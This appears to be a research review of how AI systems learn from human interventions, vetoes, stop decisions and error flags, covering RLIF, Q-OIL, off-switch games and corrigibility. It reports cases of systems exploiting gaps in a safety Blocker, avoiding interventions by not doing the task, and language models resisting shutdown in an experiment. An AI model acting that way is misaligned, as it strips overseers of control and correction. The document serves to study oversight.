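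*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the boundaries between grades from the data. Its reward model, trained on human grades from the HelpSteer projects, gives each answer a value, and learned thresholds divide the gaps between values into seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". On RewardBench, one model trained this way made 282 errors, compared with 433 when trained only on which answer was preferred. The average gap between the two values when the model was wrong also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gaps may come partly from a penalty on large thresholds, which could shrink the gaps for correct and incorrect choices alike. The best version of the method had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons with methods that give each grade a hand-chosen number.

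Neither Liu and colleagues nor Afsharrad and colleagues measured how many grades people can use consistently. On new pairs, the model trained by Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the exact human grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, but the misses include both the model's errors and the annotators'. Moving the training labels by one grade barely changed RewardBench accuracy, because the thresholds adjusted. This adjustment helps when everyone uses the scale in the same skewed way, but a single set of thresholds can't correct for both a lenient annotator and a severe one. A developer could find out how many grades are worth collecting by having the same people grade the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, and counting how often the grade changes.

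## Learning from when a human steps in, not from what the human then does

When an overseer watching a system act takes over from it, researchers call this an intervention. An intervention involves at least two judgments: that something is going wrong, and that a particular action will fix it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that people are often better at the first judgment than the second. Its example is a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right that the car is in trouble, but hard braking is a poor behavior for the car to learn, because a good driver would have slowed down much earlier.

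### Imitating the correction

In the older approach, the system learns from the human's correction. This approach grew out of imitation, in which a system learns to copy recorded demonstrations. A small mistake can take such a system into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose a system goes wrong once in 1,000 steps and can't recover. On average, it will spend about 5 steps of a 100-step task off course, but 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of steps spent off course.

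DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects expert advice in the situations the system actually gets into. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) summarizes the procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. The system acts, with the expert in control part of the time.
2. The expert labels the situations that came up with the actions they would have taken.
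3. The system trains again on the labels from every round so far.

The damage from mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In early tests, DAgger learned to steer a car in a racing game from a person's actions and to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program's actions.

People find it awkward to label actions when they aren't in control. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response feels as if the steering lags. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this probably makes the labels worse. In their method, the expert takes over when necessary, and the system learns to copy what the expert does while in control. HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

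Both methods treat the expert's action as the right answer, so neither can improve on it. If the safety driver brakes late, the car learns to brake late. Experts are also inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act partly on memory, so the same person may respond differently to the same situation.

Poor corrections can lower a real robot's success rate. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to hang a decorative knot on a hook. The task is hard even for a person operating the arm, because the knot is floppy and the hook is small. HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, but its success rate fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in its data.

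### Penalizing the step before an intervention

RLIF, which stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, makes the decision to step in the kept component. An intervention then works like a disapproval in a system that has no approvals, a comparison that *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* draws for people who block a system's dangerous actions. The method works as follows:

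1. The system acts while the overseer watches. The overseer can take over at any moment, act for a few steps and hand back control.
2. The algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step.
3. It stores every step, including those the overseer took.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to reduce the total penalty, and the cycle starts again.

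There is no reward for completing the task. The system learns only which behaviour leads to interventions.

Reinforcement learning can trace an intervention back to earlier actions. It estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus, in these experiments, 0.99 times the value of the best next action. Suppose the safety driver brakes at step 20, so step 19 gets the penalty of −1. If keeping the same speed at step 10 leads to that penalty, its value is −0.99⁹, or about −0.91. Easing off at step 10 avoids the intervention and has a value of 0. Once the car has tried both, it will learn to ease off, although the driver never demonstrated this.

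RLIF keeps the human's corrections in the data as a record of what happened when someone took a certain action in a certain situation, but it doesn't assume that the system should match them. The system will learn to avoid a correction that leads straight to another intervention, though it may end up copying one that leads out of trouble, because that correction works.

### Results with weak correctors

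Luo and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation, with a program as the overseer. One part of the program, the judge, estimated how good actions were and decided when to intervene. A separate part, the corrector, chose the actions during an intervention. The researchers usually set the program to intervene 95% of the time when the judge rated the corrector's action clearly above the system's, and 5% of the time otherwise. This design let them pair a good judge with a poor corrector.

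The table shows results for three tasks: turning a pen in a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Pen scores are success rates. In the other tasks, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

| Task and corrector's skill | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | Imitation without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
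| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With the weakest correctors, HG-DAgger did worse than imitation without corrections in all three tasks, so the bad corrections did harm. RLIF did much better than both methods on the walker and the hopper. On the pen task, it beat imitation without corrections by only ten points, which is within the variation between runs.

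The column for random timing is a control in which the overseer took over at random moments, so the timing gave no information about mistakes. With the weakest correctors, RLIF's scores fell from 64 to 28 on the pen task and from 103 to 19 on the walker, which shows how much it had relied on good timing. With the best corrector on the walker, however, random timing hardly mattered. The useful information must have come from the corrections, perhaps because RLIF penalizes the system's steps before a takeover but not the overseer's own steps. RLIF can therefore learn from good corrections even though it doesn't try to match them.

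The main experiments used a very good judge. When Luo and colleagues paired the 20% walker corrector with weaker judges, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 with a judge trained on a 60% expert's data, and to 34 with one trained on a 10% expert's data. The simulations therefore show what happens if people are much better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them, but they don't test whether people are.

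Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth by hooking and pulling it, with 95% success after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so any intervention came within seconds of the mistake that caused it.

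### A limit on the error

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy:

RLIF's shortfall ≤ the smaller of the judge's and the corrector's shortfalls + δε/(1 − γ)

The judge's shortfall is how much less than the best policy the overseer would earn by always taking the action the judge prefers. δ is how much worse an action must be before the overseer usually intervenes, ε measures how often the learned policy differs from the judge's or the corrector's choices, and γ is the discount. The limit for DAgger is the same except that it always uses the corrector's shortfall. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the judge's choices 95 and the corrector's 80. If δ is 0.4, ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 20, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 25 and DAgger's at most 40. A lower limit doesn't prove that RLIF will do better in a given case, because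 either method's shortfall may be smaller than its limit.

The proof assumes that the overseer intervenes more than half the time when an action is clearly worse than the judge's or the corrector's choice, and less than half the time otherwise. It also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for avoiding interventions, and that neither the judge's nor the corrector's behaviour would count as bad enough to call for an intervention.

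The last assumption is restrictive. If the corrector's behaviour is good enough to avoid interventions, the same proof implies that it can be worse than the judge's by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 40 in the example. The theorem therefore covers a very weak corrector only if the overseer also tolerates large mistakes. It may not cover RLIF's most impressive simulated results, which combine a weak corrector with a demanding judge.

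### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

If a system gets no reward for finishing its task, the easiest way to avoid interventions may be not to attempt it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports this failure in a simulated lunar lander. The overseer intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground, so the lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

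Pronovost and colleagues explain the failure by looking at all the policies that minimize interventions. If the overseer intervenes whenever the system departs from the best action, only the best policy remains, but if the overseer blocks just one dangerous action, almost every policy that avoids it remains, including many useless ones. They measure how informative an overseer's interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between any two remaining policies. When that difference is small, avoiding interventions is enough to learn a good policy.

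When many policies remain, something else has to decide between them. In RLIF, the underlying learning algorithm favours varied behaviour, a preference unrelated to the task. Pronovost and colleagues propose RIFT, which adds a small penalty for departing from the policy the system had before training, much like the penalty in ordinary training from human feedback. If the lander's initial policy could already roughly land, RIFT preserves that ability while removing the behaviour that led to interventions.

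The difference is large when overseers react slowly. In a test with delayed interventions, success rates were as follows:

| Delay before the intervention | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 16 steps | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |

RIFT also worked well when the overseer missed mistakes. Even when the overseer failed to react to 99% of the steps that called for an intervention, RIFT succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. False alarms lowered its success rate more because each one ended an attempt, leaving no record of what would have followed. When false alarms interrupted about 99% of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%.

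RIFT depends on the starting policy for the information that interventions lack. To check this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a starting policy only from interventions. It succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. They also proved that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies works for every task.

These experiments used simulated overseers who could only stop the system. Luo and colleagues trained RLIF on data that also included corrections and a few demonstrations, which may have guided it towards the task. The lander result therefore shows what can go wrong when the moment of intervention is nearly all the system has to learn from, but not how often this happens with human overseers who also correct the system.

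### When people step in and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied real interventions. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it in the right place. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers then trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's and the people's actions.

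People did not usually react to a single bad action. The robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground over several steps. The protocol may explain part of this result, since participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers gave them that criterion, the participants may simply have been following instructions.

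Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule for simulating overseers. With the settings that best fitted the data, the simulated overseer becomes more likely to intervene when the estimated value of the robot's situation has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps. The rule therefore describes a robot whose situation is worsening more closely than one that is stuck. When it predicted an intervention on held-out data, it was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a rule based on single bad actions and 8.4% for guessing. Progress was the better predictor, but more than four out of five predicted interventions still didn't happen.

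This is a problem for RLIF, which puts its penalty on the last step before the overseer takes over. If that step was no worse than the others, the algorithm needs many examples to infer which earlier action caused the trouble. In a separate test, four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. HG-DAgger did better than RLIF, whereas Luo and colleagues had found the opposite with simulated overseers. RLIF may have needed more time, so this result doesn't confirm that it learns to avoid the task when people supervise it.

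The choice of simulated overseer can change which method appears to be best. Teegavarapu and colleagues' ranking of the six methods was the same with their progress rule as with the four human overseers, but a rule based on single bad actions gave a different order.

People's corrections were often poor. After a corrective action, the shortest route to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in the demonstrations people gave before training. About 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% ended farther from the goal than they started. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

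Some of these corrections may be better than they look, because the reference estimates could undervalue an unfamiliar approach, such as grasping an object from the left when the reference policy prefers the right. The results still support half of Luo and colleagues' claim, that people often correct badly. But people also notice trouble late and at moments that are hard to predict.

### Using the corrections as suggestions

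Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a system should treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the system a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for each step the overseer took during an intervention. The bonus makes the system more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward shows whether they work. As interventions become rarer, the bonus has less influence.

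A simple bonus for corrected steps would train the robot to get stuck so that the overseer helps, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps. Suppose a robot gets stuck, the overseer moves it to a situation worth 0.5, and the corrected step earns a bonus of 0.1. With a discount of 0.99, the corrected step is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.60. The step that got the robot stuck is then worth 0.99 times that, or about 0.59, compared with 0.49 without the bonus.

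Q-OIL prevents this with two separate estimates of value:

- The task estimate ignores bonuses, so it gives 0.50 for the corrected step and 0.49 for the step before it.
- The optimistic estimate adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task estimate for everything afterwards. It gives 0.60 for the corrected step and still 0.49 for the step before it.

The system chooses actions using the optimistic estimate, with a weak pull towards imitating the corrections. In simulations, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, its success rate fell as the bonus grew.

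Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods in simulation and on real robots, with about 30% less human effort. The clearest evidence that the bonus helps comes from comparing Q-OIL with the same method without a bonus on two difficult tasks for a two-armed robot. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the version without the bonus never succeeded. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other version in 3. The coffee result could be due to chance, and luck in training could have affected both results.

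Both versions had the corrections in their data and imitated them weakly. The advantage came from also treating the corrected steps as promising places to explore. Poor corrections can therefore contain useful information that a system misses if it learns only from when the human intervenes. However, Q-OIL needs a signal that the task is complete, and RLIF was designed to work without one.

Zhao and colleagues also use corrections selectively, by measuring how consistent they are. In one task, operators picked up a knot in much the same way each time but varied a lot in how they hung it on a hook. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the operator's average action where the operator is consistent and gives it more freedom to follow the task reward elsewhere. It reached a stable 100% success rate on the knot task after an hour of training.

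In another task, which involved closing a bin, removing imitation from SiLRI delayed learning by about 13 minutes. Giving imitation the same weight in every situation made early learning fast, but performance fell as poor corrections accumulated. The corrections thus helped most when the system could rely on them only in some situations.

Consistency helps identify random error but not systematic error. An operator who always grasps a spoon at the same wrong angle will look reliable, and SiLRI will copy the mistake more closely than it copies a good but varied technique. The task reward can counteract this only if the robot tries other grasps often enough to find that they work better.

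Another way to use imperfect corrections is to combine them with an imperfect reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) train a system to value the corrected action above every alternative by a set margin, and also to learn from a rough reward such as points for reaching a destination. They argue that the two signals will usually be wrong in different situations, so each can make up for the other's mistakes. In Atari games and simulated highway driving, the combination matched human preferences better than the methods they compared it with.

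A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a good correction if the reason for it is unclear. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person pulling a robot arm away from a laptop. The same movement also takes the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, corrections that moved the arm didn't teach any model that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead and left the robot's path unchanged, one model learned something close to the right rule.

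## Vetoes, stop decisions and marks of error

People who take over from a robot often correct it badly, but an overseer can also object without correcting anything. A veto blocks a proposed action, a stop decision switches the system off, and a flag marks where something is wrong. A learner can tell from these signals what not to do, but not what to do instead.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A system that learns by trial and error normally has to try a bad action before it learns to avoid it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a system to learn a task without making a single catastrophic mistake, even at the start of training. Their method works as follows:

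1. A person watches the system and sees each action before it happens.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it. A safe action takes its place, and the system receives a penalty.
3. The method records each situation and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions. It then replaces the person for the rest of training.

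The method keeps the overseer's yes-or-no decision on whether to block an action. In Pong, the researchers chose moving up in advance as the safe substitute for blocked actions. In another version, the system must keep proposing actions until the Blocker allows one.

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games and chose what would count as a catastrophe in each. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so that they could react. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

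Without oversight, systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued, but the rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Road Runner was harder because the system could gain by dying at the right moment, which let it replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the system learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed to recognize the danger because this position looked unlike the others. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. Retraining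 on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A few wrong labels can do this much damage because training rewards a system for finding any gap in the Blocker.

Penalties alone were less effective. In a comparison where the researchers stopped blocking after the human phase but kept penalizing catastrophes, the systems never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because a system that had learned to avoid a mistake no longer received the penalty, and further training could make it forget what it had learned. Even after a system had mastered Pong, its probability of attempting a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently.

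The method's main weakness is the amount of human labour it needs:

labour = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the system had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 decisions. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Vetoes therefore take longer to collect as a system becomes safer. For a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

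The chosen catastrophes were also easy to veto, because someone with no skill at the game could prevent them at the last moment. Many mistakes can't be prevented this way. By the time a player is about to lose a point in Pong, the decisive error may be hundreds of frames in the past.

Later work has tried to reduce the labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combined human intervention with a system that learns to predict the results of its actions, which could in principle recognize a dangerous action without trying it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate AI agent to decide when to intervene in a robot's actions, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person only as a backstop. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a system should use human oversight if the overseer has limited capacity.

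### When it pays to accept a stop decision

The Atari systems had no way to get around a veto. A more capable system might be able to disable its off switch, and almost any goal would give it a reason to, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a system would do better to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the person knows whether U is positive and decides accordingly. The expected values are then

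acting: E[U]

switching off: 0

deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

For example, suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The person's decision reveals only the sign of U, which is enough for this choice.

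Real people make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) represents this with a person who acts rationally only with a certain probability. In the example, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 2 × 0.4 × e = 0.6 − 1.4e

This stays positive until e is about 0.43, so the robot should defer even to someone who is right only 60% of the time. The robot has less reason to defer if it is already confident that the action is good:

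| Chance that U is +1 (otherwise −2) | Best value without deferring | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they proved that

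advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's decisions depending on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

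Their model also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, following the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. In the example above, such a person might wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 0.34.

A robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences can't choose a useful action to propose, so a designer shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

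The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot may do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for deference, along with a robot that isn't overconfident and a person whose decisions are reasonably rational.

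*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a perfectly rational person isn't enough to ensure that a robot defers to them if the robot knows something they don't. In the paper's example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files, which works on only one version of the person's operating system, old or new. Only the assistant knows which version the code works on, and only the person knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

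| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has old version | +3 | −5 |
| Person has new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new version, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, although it and the person want the same outcome.

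If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make the right decision every time, and the average would rise to 2. A stop decision is therefore more useful when the overseer knows what the system knows. But Garber and colleagues proved that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, can make the best policy defer less often.

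### Obeying people who make mistakes

A robot that always obeys can't do better than the person who gives the orders. Suppose an owner tells a delivery robot each morning which of two routes to take. The same route is always better, and the owner chooses it on 70% of days, at random, so an obedient robot also takes it on 70% of days. But after 11 days, the route that the owner has ordered more often has a 92% chance of being the better one, so a robot that followed the majority of past orders would usually do better.

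*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a robot has a correct model of the person, acting on the preferences it infers from all the person's orders is at least as good as always obeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns more, it comes to follow an order only when the order is right.

The proof assumes that the person's mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are less likely. It doesn't cover an owner who always orders the slower route out of habit, because the robot would mistake the habit for a preference.

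Disobedience is also risky if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the robot considers only distance and tolls, but the owner also wants it to avoid a school. Orders to avoid the school will look like mistakes to the robot, which may override them. In simulations, robots with missing factors disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra factors were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many factors rather than too few.

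They also propose a test for missing factors. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it infers from each order alone would lead it to the same action. If the model is complete, they nearly always should, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this test helped robots with missing factors and did not harm the others.

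In response to both lines of work, Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a system's model can be wrong in ways that no such safeguard covers. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. In 10% of systems, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system calculates +54 instead of −50. A faulty system therefore expects to gain from the risky action whatever the person prefers, and takes it regardless of orders. The −50 outcome then occurs 5% of the time, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the system.

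An off switch that works by persuasion doesn't help. The faulty system calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and that shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores the order. It can learn the person's preferences from the order, but it would continue under any preferences it considers possible. The outcome is better if the programmers build in a rule that the system shuts down when told to. The person can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown, which is worth 1 when the system works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This protection still fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

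A system that treats a stop order as evidence will obey only if its model allows that the person might be right. A binding rule doesn't need a correct model, but it works only if the system can't or won't get around it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving safety goals, including obedience to shutdown orders, strict priority over the task. It also proves that no single reward can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every problem of the kind it studies.

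Evidence on how AI systems respond to shutdown is limited. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI models working through a series of questions learned that requesting the next question would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. When the instructions told models to accept shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Most results for the twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper argues that such findings are far too weak to show that advanced systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down.

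### Ruling out one answer

Some overseers can't say which answer is right but can rule one out. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Researchers call this kind of judgment a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses complementary labels to measure an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer.

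Each question has K options, each with its own specialist. For every question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" reveals the answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

The developer then looks at the questions that received a "no" and counts how often the system avoided the rejected option. Call this share q. It overstates the system's accuracy, because an answer can avoid the rejected option and still be wrong. If the system's true accuracy is A, it avoids the rejected option whenever it is right. When it is wrong, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options, so the system avoids it with a probability of (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

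q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected option 93.3% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%. A system that was always wrong would still avoid it two-thirds of the time.

Because the formula multiplies q by K − 1, it also multiplies any sampling error in q. Matching the precision of one known answer takes

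1 + (K − 2)/A

complementary labels. For four options and an accuracy of 80%, this is 3.5, so 1,050 rejections are as informative as 300 known answers. For 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71. In practice the specialists also provide some known answers. With four options, 1,000 questions should produce about 250 "yes" answers and 750 "no" answers, which together are worth about 464 known answers.

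Yin and colleagues tested the method on question sets with known answers. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, the model GPT-5-nano had an overall accuracy of 78.0%. Estimates from 300 known answers averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Estimates from 300 rejections averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points. Combining 300 known answers with nine times as many rejections gave 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports that had to be sorted into 16 industries. There, the estimate from rejections alone was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

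The researchers also used rejections to improve AI systems. Two automated design programs, ADAS and AFlow, used scores based on complementary labels to search for better ways to organize a language model's work. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. This shows that rejections can guide a search, but the researchers reported results from whichever of two scoring methods worked better, which favours their systems.

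ADAS reached 47.2% on the science questions when it used q as its score and 42.4% when it used the corrected accuracy. On the medical questions, the corrected accuracy did better, at 67.8% against 61.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra noise in the corrected score. But the correction multiplies real differences and noise by the same factor, and it never changes which of two candidates scores higher on the same questions. The difference must come from chance or from how the search programs respond to the size of the scores.

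No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the "no" labels from the known answers, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliably real specialists can rule things out. Yin and colleagues discuss the problem of mistaken and biased specialists but leave it to future work.

According to the formulas, such mistakes could noticeably lower the estimate of the system's accuracy. Suppose there are four options, the system is 80% accurate, and specialists wrongly reject their own option 10% of the time when it is the right answer. Out of 1,000 questions, 250 go to the specialist for the right answer, who wrongly rejects it in 25. The system answers about 20 of these 25 correctly, and each correct answer counts against it. This lowers q from 93.3% to 91.0% and the estimated accuracy from 80% to 73%. A perfect system would appear to be only 90% accurate.

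Collecting more labels could reveal this problem but would not correct it. If the specialists are reliable, the system's accuracy on the "yes" questions should match the estimate from the "no" questions. A gap that persists over several thousand questions would suggest that specialists are rejecting correct answers.

### Marking the first wrong step

A flag can also show where a long piece of reasoning goes wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people check solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time, and used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions.

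One reason to stop at the first mistake is that marking its location adds little work. Without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for the first mistake anyway. For a ten-step solution, the mark distinguishes 11 possibilities, including no error, while an overall verdict distinguishes two.

Another reason is that later steps are hard to judge. Suppose a solution states that 3 × 7 = 24 and then adds 6 to get 30. The addition is correct, but it starts from a wrong number. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models find the earliest mistake, ignores everything after the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the problem by judging each step together with all the steps before it. Once there is an error in that sequence, every longer sequence contains it too.

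Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was correct. They multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution, so steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 gave a score of 0.28. When they used this model to select from many solutions written by a version of GPT-4, the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the selected solution was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

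The two models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the step labels. To isolate it, the researchers used their large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller models on identical solutions. Step labels still worked much better than verdicts on whole solutions. In another experiment with the smaller models, choosing to label convincing solutions that reached wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

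*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the first error in a solution without human labels. The method inserts a mark after each step, "+" for the steps before a supposed error and "−" for the error itself, and measures the probability a language model assigns to that pattern. It scores several solutions together and trains a second model to find the most probable patterns. The method located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it judged each solution separately.

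Their model chose solutions about as well as several models trained on human labels. When they used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, systems also exploited its mistakes less often than those of a model trained on human labels. But human labels still help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the model with the most step-by-step training data was the best overall at finding first errors, and a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

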